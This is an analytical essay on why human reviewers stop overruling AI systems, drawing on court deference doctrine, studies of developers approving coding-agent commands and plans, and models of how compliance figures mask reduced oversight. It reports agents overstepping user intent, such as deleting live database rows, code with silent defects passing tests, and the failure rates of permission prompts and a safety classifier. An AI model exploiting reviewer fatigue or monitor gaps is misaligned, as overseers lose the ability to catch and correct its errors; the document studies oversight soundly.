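Judges classified the question differently in 2024 than in 1984, although they had not become experts on pollution or fishing in between. The meaning of "source" looks like an engineering question if one thinks about boilers and emissions, and a legal question if one thinks about the words of a statute. An overseer's sense of competence therefore depends partly on how they define the domain. A reviewer who regards the database change as a question of database security may feel unable to judge it. If they instead ask whether temporary staff should be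 able to read customers' medical details, they may find that they can answer, and need an engineer only to tell them whether the change would allow it.

Partial deference can also turn into withdrawal. A reviewer who rejects only designs that no competent engineer would accept, but does not know what a competent engineer would accept, will reject almost nothing. The reviewer is then formally applying a test without using their own judgment.

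### Confusion and relief in Chevron

Stevens's remark is good evidence that a lack of competence influenced *Chevron*, but that lack did not settle the case alone. The justices first voted four to three for the EPA. Blackmun put question marks beside three of the four votes for the agency. Justice Byron White called his vote "very shaky", and Stevens was "not at rest" about his. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's papers show the same hesitancy, according to ABC 17 News. Percival concludes that the doctrine grew partly out of the justices' frustration with complicated regulatory programmes. The Court's staff disliked such programmes too. In 1991 one of Blackmun's clerks told him that the clerks all called a pair of water pollution petitions "those horrible EPA cases".

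Deferring to the agency also saved work. The legal scholar Merrill, in *Step Zero after City of Arlington*, attributes much of the test's appeal to how easily courts could apply it. Blackmun wrote "Whew!" on the first page of the draft opinion, and Merrill suggested in an earlier article that this may have been relief at not having to engage further with a complicated issue. Stiglitz, in *Deference Realities*, cites the remark in arguing that courts cannot examine most agency decisions afresh and so have an incentive to defer whatever the official rule is. This would fit his finding that agencies' success in court did not consistently follow changes in that rule.

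One word in a margin is weak evidence of motive. Blackmun had already voted for the agency, so he may just have been glad that a colleague had found a way to explain the result. Lack of knowledge and lack of time are also hard to separate, even in principle. A justice who spent a month on the Clean Air Act would probably have been less confused, so "I do not understand this" can also mean "I do not want to spend a month on it." A reviewer of AI who says it could mean either, and may not know which.

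The published opinion in *Chevron* put more weight on authority. Stevens wrote that arguments about the wisdom of the EPA's policy should be addressed to legislators and administrators, not to judges. Ten years later, in a private exchange that Percival reports, two justices disagreed about which ground the doctrine rested on. The EPA had interpreted a hazardous waste law in an internal memorandum, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist asked whether such a "half-baked" document deserved as much deference as a formal rule. Justice Antonin Scalia thought it could, because *Chevron* was about which branch gets to resolve an ambiguity first. He cared only whether the document gave the agency's authoritative view.

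Each answer makes sense on its own premise, though the Court rejected Scalia's position by eight votes to one in 2001. If an overseer defers because the other party has the authority, how carefully that party decided does not matter. It matters a great deal if the overseer defers because the other party knows more, since a hasty decision may not draw on that knowledge. This suggests that a reviewer who defers to an AI system because it is more competent should defer less when the system has skipped its tests, lacked access to the relevant files, or answered in a hurry. A reviewer who approves those outputs just as readily is probably approving them for some other reason.

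### Who has the final say

Two legal scholars question the idea that the political question doctrine is mainly about courts declining to decide cases. Grove (2015), in *The Lost History of the Political Question Doctrine*, notes that John Harrison had recognised that the Supreme Court accepted some decisions of the other branches as binding. On Harrison's view, in most of the Court's political question cases, the Court treats another body's application of the law to the facts as final, and then often decides the rest of the case. In *Luther v. Borden*, the justices accepted the President's recognition of Rhode Island's charter government, then considered whether that government had lawfully declared martial law, and ruled for the militiamen. Harrison puts *Gilligan* in a smaller group of cases, in which courts limit the orders they will give to officials on sensitive matters, mostly military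 ones.

If Harrison is right, most political question cases are about who has the authority to decide, so they are a poor analogy for a reviewer who defers for lack of knowledge. In those cases, the law had already given Congress or the President the final say, and the judges accepted that. When a reviewer stops judging an AI system's work on databases, the system gains the final say in practice, though nobody decided to give it that authority.

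Grove argues that nineteenth-century courts used the label "political question" for matters of fact, such as which country controlled a foreign territory. (Harrison calls these legal questions.) Courts took the executive's answer as conclusive "whether the executive be right or wrong", but still decided constitutional claims themselves. In her account, the modern doctrine dates only from *Baker v. Carr* in 1962, when the Supreme Court also declared that it would decide for itself whether the Constitution gives a matter to another branch. She argues that the Court has since used the doctrine mostly to claim questions for the courts.

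*Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012) concerned an act of Congress that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace on their passports. The State Department refused to follow it, and the lower courts treated the dispute as a political question. The Supreme Court disagreed, because it only had to decide what the law meant and whether it was constitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court's view was that the difficulty of this task was no reason to avoid it.

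Grove's account fits a declared withdrawal in AI review. A reviewer, or the organisation that employs them, could announce that nobody will judge the AI's tax work for six months, and reconsider after that. They would still control who decides. If the reviewer withdraws silently, the organisation may not know that there is anything to reconsider.

### A test for telling the reasons apart

One way to find out why a reviewer approved an AI's decision is to ask whether they would have overruled it if they had been given more time, an expert's help, or a guarantee that the organisation would act on their objection.

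A small extension of the earlier calculation shows why these offers separate the reasons. *M* and *C* are again the harms of a missed error and of a mistaken overruling. Let *p* be the chance, in the reviewer's view, that the output is wrong, *q* the chance that the organisation acts on an objection, and *K* the cost of preparing one. Objecting is worthwhile when:

*q*(*pM* − (1 − *p*)*C*) > *K*

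Suppose a missed error costs eight hours, a mistaken overruling costs one hour, and the reviewer thinks there is a 25% chance that the output is wrong. The expression in brackets is then worth 1.25 hours. If an objection takes half an hour to prepare and the organisation always acts on it, the reviewer should object. Three changes can each reverse that conclusion:

- The reviewer is so busy that preparing the objection effectively costs two hours. More time would lower *K*.
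- The organisation acts on only 30% of objections, so the expected gain falls to about 0.38 hours. A guarantee would raise *q* to 1.
- The reviewer cannot tell good outputs from bad and knows only that the AI is wrong 10% of the time. The expression in brackets is then slightly negative. An expert's help would move *p* towards 0 or 1, depending on the output.

The test works only on outputs that are wrong, since a well-informed reviewer with plenty of time should still approve a correct one. An organisation could take faulty outputs that its reviewers had approved, mix them with correct ones so that reviewers can't assume every output is faulty, and give them to several groups of reviewers. One group would get extra time, another an expert, and another the guarantee. A comparison group would only be told to open and read each output. If that group catches the errors, the original reviewers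 probably had not read the outputs.

Extra time also lets a reviewer learn, so the organisation should allow only as much as a competent reader would need. The expert should explain how the code works without saying whether it is acceptable; otherwise the reviewer may defer to the expert instead of the AI. If none of the offers makes a difference, the reviewer may believe that the decision belongs to someone else, or may have examined the output and mistakenly agreed with it. Asking them to explain why the output is right should help distinguish the two.

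The Supreme Court once faced something close to this test. Eight months after the Court turned Ohio away, Illinois asked it to stop Milwaukee and other cities from discharging sewage into Lake Michigan. The Court again declined to try the case itself and sent Illinois to a federal district court, which it considered better able to establish the facts. The Court was willing to let federal judges decide a pollution dispute between states once another court could find the facts, so its reluctance probably had more to do with the work involved than with a belief that such disputes belonged to another branch.

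## Evidence that human reviewers stop overruling AI systems

No published study appears to have made the three offers to reviewers who had approved faulty AI work. We have to infer their reasons from research done for other purposes, mostly on software developers who supervise coding agents. That research leaves little doubt that many reviewers approve things they have not judged, but it is much harder to establish whether they do so because they feel unable to judge them.

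### The permission-prompt study

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks. It also reports that about half of the people who ran the agent from a command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

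Most commands are probably safe, so 97% could be roughly the right approval rate. The experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoided this ambiguity because every tester should have refused the dangerous command. The company hired the testers, who were professionals, through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

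Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The company put the same commands to an automated classifier, an AI model that decides whether each proposed action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 commands that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
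| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

The experiment has limits. The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because the environment was built for the study and they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product that lets customers run the agent for longer without stopping. Anthropic reports how often the classifier blocked the dangerous commands, but not how often the classifier or the testers blocked safe ones in the same sessions.

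The company found a similar pattern in real use when it had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

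### The change of default

On August 14, 2026, a week after publishing these results, the company made the classifier the default for new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The classifier now judges each command, and the user sees a request only in certain cases, such as after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session.

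The company announced in advance that it was withdrawing human reviewers from one task, approving individual commands. It gave its evidence, let users switch back, and advised them to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Many users had already quietly stopped reviewing commands, either by switching off the prompts or by clicking "approve" without reading.

The withdrawal differs from *Gilligan*, in which the Supreme Court left the training of the National Guard to the other branches, because something other than the agent still checks each command. It is more like the Court's decision to send Illinois to a district court better placed to find the facts. However, the check is done by a classifier, another AI model from the company that made the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that an earlier version of the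 classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The article calls the classifier a substantial improvement for someone who has turned the prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

The company's reason for the change was that the classifier catches more than a typical user does. That is a claim about how well people perform the task, and people can perform badly at a task they understand well.

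### Why users reject plans and approve commands

Users rejected plans 13 times as often as commands, possibly because they were more competent to judge plans. A plan describes the agent's proposed actions in ordinary language, and the user knows better than anyone whether they want them. A shell command, an instruction to the computer's operating system, can be a line of symbols that few people can read.

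The gap has other possible explanations. A user sees perhaps one plan for every few dozen commands, and a mistake in the plan can spoil all the work that follows, so the plan deserves more attention. A user may also reject a plan only because they have thought of something they would prefer. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, overall strategy tends to be where users most want to exercise judgment. Users with that preference may also be able to judge the commands.

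Users may also think of commands as the agent's job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which an AI model attributed each decision to the user or to the agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt from a user whom the model rated an expert at the task set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five for a novice, and the gap appeared in every kind of work. This is a reason to doubt that people delegate mainly out of ignorance, since one would then expect novices to delegate more than experts. However, novices may simply have asked for smaller things.

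The decline within a session is easier to interpret. A tester does not know less about shell commands after 50 prompts than after five, so lack of competence cannot explain why refusals fell from 17% to 5%. Fatigue can explain the drop, as can testers reasonably inferring from 50 harmless prompts that the next will be harmless too, which gives them less reason to read it. Some of the decline may also come from differences between testers, because people who click quickly would be more likely to get past 50 prompts and Anthropic does not report whether it planted the command at a random point.

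Even early in a session, though, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, and fatigue explains little of that. They may have already been in the habit of clicking "approve", thought nothing was at stake in a test, or not understood the command. The company could have separated the last explanation from the others by showing testers the command again afterwards and asking whether it was dangerous, but it doesn't report doing so.

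Approval prompts sometimes give users too little information to judge an AI agent's action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Even an expert could not have judged the request from that prompt alone, so these users lacked information more than competence, and a better prompt could have supplied that information.

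### Looks Fine to Me

In October 2026, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment, *Looks Fine to Me*, using work in which knowledge matters more. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed a set of automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. For instance, code meant to keep a running total of a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

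Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The exact percentages mean little, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they rated their own skill. But the trend is what one would expect if catching a defect takes knowledge. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

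A reviewer can miss a defect without deferring to the AI, however. Most of these participants seem to have believed they had checked the work. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the required checks, such as trying an example of their own or asking the agent to look again. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they judged the evidence for themselves but did not understand what it meant.

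Participants' confidence ratings fit this reading. In 34 of the 43 cases in which a participant missed the defect and rated their confidence, the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5. The ratings are ambiguous, though, because participants were rating their confidence that the solution met the requirements. Someone who did not understand the code could still give a high rating if they trusted the agent.

The explanations participants gave afterwards are closer to deference. One understood what the code should produce but not all of how it worked, so they accepted it and ran the tests. Another accepted code because writing it independently would have taken too long. A third put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues had also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who mostly described saving effort. They checked less when they were rushed, when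 the task was unimportant, or when the AI had been right several times in a row. One called this "more of a discipline problem" and denied that awareness was the problem.

Unlike the testers in the permission-prompt study, these participants improved as they went on, fixing 27.8% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51.4% in the second three. Between the two rounds, the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed, and some said they then began to suspect a trap. Six tasks are also much less tiring than 50 prompts. The improvement suggests that reviewers can start looking harder again once they learn that they have missed something, though the effect may not last long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between, and the second figure comes from just six people.

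### Reviewing code in an unfamiliar language

The most direct evidence of competence-based deference comes from interviews with people working outside their expertise. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, all of whom used coding agents at least weekly for professional work. One described reviewing code that relied on a library (a package of ready-made code) they had never used. In such cases, the developer said, "I usually will have to trust the model." The researchers call this epistemic deference and describe it as trust by necessity.

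A second developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had "reviewed every line and they looked legit", but admitted they were no judge of Go. A line can look right to an experienced programmer because it resembles good code in other languages, so this kind of review would miss mistakes specific to Go. The developer was still using some judgment, but a record of the review would show only that they had read every line, and not how little they were able to catch.

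Several others lacked the judgment they needed, so they relied on something easier to check. One gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident if the agents agreed. This check helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

These accounts fit the definition of competence-based deference better than anything in the permission-prompt study, because the developers gave lack of knowledge as their reason. But there are very few of them, and 12 of the 17 people interviewed worked for the same technology company as the researchers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that experts rely too much on AI just outside their own field, and argue that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight needs. However, their example of a developer using an unfamiliar language comes from the same interviews, and Passi is an author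 of both papers, so it adds no independent support.

Other developers report that unfamiliarity makes them more careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 63.6% said they look harder at requests they did not expect. One interviewee reads more closely when something is unfamiliar, and another prefers to make changes such as installing drivers personally. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approve by default. Interviewees attributed this to familiarity and the large number of requests.

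The two sets of interviews can both be accurate, because refusing takes much more work in one situation than in the other. A user who refuses a strange command loses a few seconds, and the agent often finds another way. A developer who rejects code in a language they do not know may have to learn the language to replace it. A reviewer who feels unqualified to judge may therefore defer only when refusing would take a lot of work. A user may also understand a request that they did not expect.

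### Lack of knowledge or lack of time

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The question combined lack of understanding and lack of time, so the answers cannot show which mattered more. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to agree, which suggests that workload plays a part.

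The survey also suggests that people skip reviews even when the stakes are high. For six of the seven kinds of action, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did. Care in reviewing code also did not reliably carry over to reviewing actions. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

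If reviewers withdraw from domains they do not understand, the same person should give an agent more freedom in some kinds of work than in others. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and average differences between activities explained 2.1%. The low second figure does not rule out withdrawal by domain, because one developer may be weak on security and another on testing, and such differences would cancel out in the activity averages. They would show up in the remaining 70.3%, which also contains measurement error and anything else the survey did not capture. Researchers would have to know how much each developer understood about each activity to find competence-based deference there.

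### Professional analysts

Skilled people also go along with an AI system in their own field. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts each did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The analysis required decisions with more than one reasonable answer, such as what to measure or how to read ambiguous evidence. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time.

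Some of that agreement would have happened anyway. If each decision had two options that analysts would otherwise have chosen equally often, 86% agreement would mean that the agent's advice determined their choice in about 72% of cases and matched it by chance in half of the other 28%. That is still a large effect for advice whose direction was random and so carried no information about which option was better.

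The analysts did not know that, and they may have assumed that the agent had a reason for its preference. They were qualified to make these decisions, so the result is weak evidence that people defer because they lack skill. It is also not evidence that they would accept an error, because either choice was defensible. In *Chevron* terms, they let the agent choose between permissible readings. An analyst who would reject a wrong method might still let the agent make most of the choices that set an analysis's direction, and neither the analyst nor a colleague checking the result would find a mistake.

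### Changing the method of review

A reviewer who stops approving individual commands may have started to oversee the agent in another way. Anthropic published data on this in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026). According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rise from about 5% of the agent's work steps to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

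If that is correct, experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent but still use their own judgment. The figures might also rise for other reasons. *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's repost of the company's text, includes the caveat that the agent required manual approval by default, so some users may only have been setting it up as they had always wanted it. People who distrust the agent are also less likely to reach their 750th session. Users who interrupt more often are clearly watching some of the time, but the interruption rate does not measure how many errors they miss.

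Several other studies describe similar changes of method. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent work. They wrote instructions and agreed on a plan beforehand, divided the job into small pieces, and reviewed the code at the end. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) finds that developers delegate review to other agents more than any other supervisory task, but often keep certain points to inspect themselves. Some look at the work only after agents have reviewed it several times, because they think people and agents catch different kinds of errors.

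Whether a new method still counts as oversight depends on what it can reveal. One of Dhanorkar's developers argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. Those people would still be judging the agent's work through the tests, but a developer who lets the agent write the tests and checks only that they pass has handed over that judgment too. The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* all passed the automatic checks, and at least one participant took a pass as proof that the code was correct.

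Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated in other ways. Those developers tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access. The survey relied on self-reports and measured only some of the ways developers might compensate, but it suggests that not everyone makes the change of method seen in Anthropic's data.

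### Which findings bear on competence

The developer who trusted the model about an unfamiliar library is the clearest case of competence-based deference. The participant who accepted code without understanding all of it comes close, and the developer who released a feature in Go is a partial case. The survey answers about approving code that people did not fully understand are also relevant, but they mix lack of knowledge with lack of time. The higher catch rate among advanced programmers shows that knowledge affects whether a reviewer can find an error. This gives less knowledgeable reviewers a reason to defer, but it does not show that they do.

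Lack of competence could explain the 97% approval rate and the gap between plans and commands, but so could several other factors. The decline during a session and the growth of automatic approval with experience suggest fatigue, habit or trust. The analysts' choices show that an agent can steer even people who have the relevant skill.

All the direct evidence of competence-based deference comes from studies in which a few people described their own behaviour, mostly on single pieces of work. None of these studies followed a reviewer who stopped overruling the AI in one whole domain but continued to overrule it in others. A study could look for this by giving the same reviewers work from a familiar field and an unfamiliar one, with similar stakes, deadlines and planted errors, and asking them each time whether they had judged the work or trusted the system.

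## Why compliance figures do not show the withdrawal

An organisation probably already counts how many decisions its reviewer approves and how many corrections the AI carries out. Both figures can rise when the reviewer stops overruling the AI in one domain, and people usually read a rise in either as good news, so the organisation may not notice the withdrawal.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a year for a company, of which 400 are technical and the rest concern routine work or policy. In year one the reviewer judges all 1,000 and issues 120 corrections. For simplicity, assume that each correction addresses a different real error and that carrying out the correction fixes the error.

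| Domain | Real errors | Corrections issued | Corrections carried out | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 55 | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| Policy | 35 | 30 | 29 | 97% |
| Technical | 60 | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Total | 150 | 120 | 106 | 88% |

In year two the AI makes the same number of errors in each domain, but the reviewer has concluded that the technical work is beyond them and approves all 400 technical decisions. Nothing else changes. The AI carries out 78 of the 80 remaining corrections, so the compliance rate rises to 97.5%. The correction rate, the share of all actual errors that someone finds and fixes, falls from 106 out of 150 (71%) to 78 out of 150 (52%).

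The overall compliance rate is an average across domains, weighted by the number of corrections in each, so dropping the domain with the lowest rate raises the overall rate. A school could likewise raise its average mark by excusing its weakest pupils from the exam. The rate can also stay level while oversight gets worse. If the AI had carried out 39 of the 40 technical corrections in year one, compliance would have been 97.5% in both years, while the correction rate fell from 78% to 52%.

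Compliance may be lowest where the overseer knows least. *Rational Remedies* (2019), a study of court orders that tell states how to meet their international obligations, suggests that judges write less clear orders when they are unsure how to bring about a change, and that this lowers compliance. A reviewer who only half understands a database design may similarly ask the AI to "make this safer" without saying which line to change. If so, a reviewer who withdraws from their weakest domain will usually be dropping the one with the worst compliance.

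### The terms nobody observes

Let *N* be the number of decisions, *J* the number on which the reviewer used their own judgment, *I* the number of corrections issued, *D* the number carried out, and *W* the number of decisions that were actually wrong. The four measures are then:

- Compliance rate = *D* / *I*
- Approval rate = (*N* − *I*) / *N*
- Coverage = *J* / *N*
- Correction rate = *D* / *W*

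The last formula depends on the simplifying assumption that every correction is right. In practice some are mistaken, and the compliance rate counts obeying a mistaken correction as a success.

The company can get *N* and *I* from its records, and *D* with some checking. It has no record of *W*, since anyone with a complete list of the wrong decisions could fix them. It knows *J* only if the reviewer notes which decisions they really judged, which a reviewer who withdraws silently does not do.

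The correction rate can also be written as a product:

*D* / *W* = (*D* / *I*) × (*I* / *W*)

The first factor is the compliance rate, and the second is the catch rate, the share of errors that the reviewer flags. The product is 88.3% × 80% in year one and 97.5% × 53.3% in year two. The company can see that the compliance rate rose by about 9 percentage points, but it cannot see that the catch rate fell by almost 27, because the catch rate contains *W*.

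The uncorrected errors follow the same pattern. They rose from 44 in year one to 72 in year two. Errors the reviewer missed rose from 30 to 70, while the failures on record, in which the AI did not carry out a correction, fell from 14 to 2.

The approval rate rises too, from 88% to 92%, because the reviewer now objects to 80 decisions instead of 120. It would rise by the same amount if the reviewer kept checking everything as before and the AI stopped making technical errors.

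| | Year one | Year two: reviewer withdraws | Year two: AI makes no technical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections issued | 120 | 80 | 80 |
| Compliance rate | 88% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Approval rate | 88% | 92% | 92% |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Real errors | 150 | 150 | 90 |
| Correction rate | 71% | 52% | 87% |
| Errors left in place | 44 | 72 | 12 |

Everything the company can count is the same in both versions of year two, but one version leaves six times as many errors as the other. The high approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is ambiguous in the same way. Breaking the figures down by domain does not distinguish the two versions, because in both the reviewer approves every technical decision and issues no technical corrections. The compliance rate for the technical domain is then 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, and a monthly report would probably leave the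 cell blank.

The correction rate can also mislead, though less often. If the AI stopped making routine and policy errors but still made 60 technical ones, and the reviewer caught as many of those as in year one, the correction rate would fall from 71% to 47% even though the number of uncorrected errors would fall from 44 to 32. A company that could measure the correction rate would therefore also want to know how many errors remain.

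A public body's compliance figure can stay steady while the share of cases it investigates changes. In England, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* puts compliance with its recommendations above 99%. Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman sees 15% increase in number of new complaints registered* reports that the ombudsman dealt with 22,010 complaints and enquiries that year and investigated 4,441 complaints in detail, or about 20%. Two years earlier it had investigated 4,301 out of 16,963 cases, about 25%, according to its *Ombudsman publishes Annual Report and Accounts* (2023). The compliance figure does not show this change. The change is not evidence of a withdrawal, however, because the two totals may not count exactly the same things and many of the extra enquiries may not have needed an investigation.

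### Asking for less

An overseer can also keep compliance high by issuing only corrections that the other party finds easy to accept. In the 1990s, scholars of international relations debated a similar possibility after several noticed that states mostly keep to their treaties even though nobody punishes violations.

In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) gave reasons to expect this. Reconsidering every commitment takes time that officials would rather spend on urgent matters, and bureaucracies follow established rules by habit. States also negotiate the treaties themselves, so the terms tend to suit them. Chayes and Chayes argued that states often fall short for reasons other than a calculation that cheating would benefit them. Scholars who took this view, known as the managerial school, preferred clearer rules, technical help and consultation to punishment.

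Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but doubted that this showed enforcement was unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who suspects that music rehearsals are a waste of money. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and 15 in a district that has not. She counts few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But she did not record what the orchestras played, and those in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

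For treaties, the equivalent of a piece's difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They model two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With the numbers they chose, two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. Countries unwilling to punish each other would therefore sign only shallow treaties and comply with them.

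Some of the history fits the view that states comply more when a treaty requires little change. The second treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%, close to what both sides had planned anyway. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals required by the Montreal Protocol came before states ratified it. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious, and states broke it often. One Japanese warship was 95% heavier than Japan had announced.

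The argument's main weakness is that nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. Around the end of the Cold War, the superpowers agreed to cut strategic nuclear warheads by 40% with no provision for enforcement, which looks like deep cooperation. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so earlier Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what the country would have done without the treaty. They may be right, but a critic could fairly say that a similar answer could be given for almost any treaty that does not fit the argument.

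Both sides also think that states write treaties to suit themselves, which leads Chayes and Chayes to expect compliance and Downs and colleagues to be unimpressed by it. Chayes and Chayes give one of the best examples of compliance without success. Members of the International Whaling Convention kept fully to its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Chayes and Chayes still consider compliance a reasonable first approximation to effectiveness, since states usually design treaties to reduce the problem at hand.

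They doubt, however, that anyone can measure the general level of compliance. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is not obvious how to count the borders it left alone. The compliance rate for a reviewer's corrections avoids this problem because it counts only explicit requests. The rate is therefore easy to calculate, but the reviewer determines the denominator by deciding which corrections to request.

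A reviewer can withdraw without issuing fewer corrections, by asking for less in each one. Suppose the reviewer again issues 40 technical corrections in year two, but they only ask the AI to rename variables or add comments, and the AI carries out 39 of them. Compliance across all domains is 117 out of 120, or 97.5%, and the company sees the usual number of corrections in every domain. If none of the 40 addresses a real error, the correction rate is still 52%.

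### Avoiding defiance

Some overseers may hold back because they expect to be ignored. *Pushing Boundaries* (Schroeder, 2022) looks for this at Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which can strike down federal laws but relies on politicians to respect its rulings.

His model begins with a court that does not know whether it faces lawmakers who would obey an unwelcome ruling or lawmakers who would evade it. Let *v* be what removing an unconstitutional law is worth to the court, and *x* the damage that open defiance would do to its standing. Striking the law is worthwhile only if the chance of defiance is below:

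*v* / (*v* + *x*)

If the damage is three times the value, the court should give way once it thinks the chance of defiance is above 25%.

How a law was made can give the court clues about whether lawmakers would obey a ruling against it. When experts warn that a bill is probably unconstitutional, lawmakers who would obey the court have a reason to amend it, since losing would embarrass them and force them to legislate again. Lawmakers who intend to evade a ruling have less to fear from losing. A majority that ignores a credible warning is therefore more likely to defy the court, although some will be bluffing. The model predicts that the court will sometimes uphold such laws even though it thinks they are unconstitutional.

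Schroeder tested this on 417 provisions in 275 federal laws adopted between 1977 and 2015 and later challenged. The court struck down 213, or 51%. For each provision, he searched the final parliamentary debate and the members' voting declarations for warnings that it was unconstitutional. Opposition members had questioned 102 provisions, and members of the governing parties only 34. He treats the governing parties' warnings as more credible because those members had to criticise their own side.

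The estimated chance that the court would strike down a provision was about 10 percentage points higher when only the opposition had objected than when nobody had. When governing members had objected too, the chance was about 21 points lower than when only the opposition had. If credible warnings simply identified bad laws, the court should have been most likely to strike down a provision when governing members had questioned it.

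The result is surprising and fits the model, but it rests on those 34 provisions. In one of the two main versions of the analysis, the estimate for governing members' warnings could plausibly be zero. The laws were also unusual. They included asylum restrictions, counter-terrorism powers and financial rescues during the euro crisis, which a court might uphold for reasons unrelated to defiance. The court may also simply have disagreed with the critics. In the early 1990s more than 100 members of the governing coalition objected to limits on claims for property expropriated in eastern Germany, and the court found the limits constitutional. Schroeder adjusted for policy area and for bills that both main parties had proposed, but he acknowledges that restraint is hard to separate from agreement.

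Schroeder did not measure how often politicians complied, but a hypothetical example shows how deference can affect the compliance rate. Suppose a court thinks 100 laws are unconstitutional, and politicians would defy its rulings on 20 of them. If it strikes down all 100, compliance is 80% and 80 laws stop being enforced. If it could identify those 20 and upheld them, compliance would be 100% and the same 80 laws would stop being enforced, but the public would no longer learn that the other 20 were unconstitutional. Some lawmakers bluff, however, so the court may also uphold laws on which they would have backed down. If it upholds 30 laws, including 10 of these, compliance is still 100% but only 70 laws stop being enforced.

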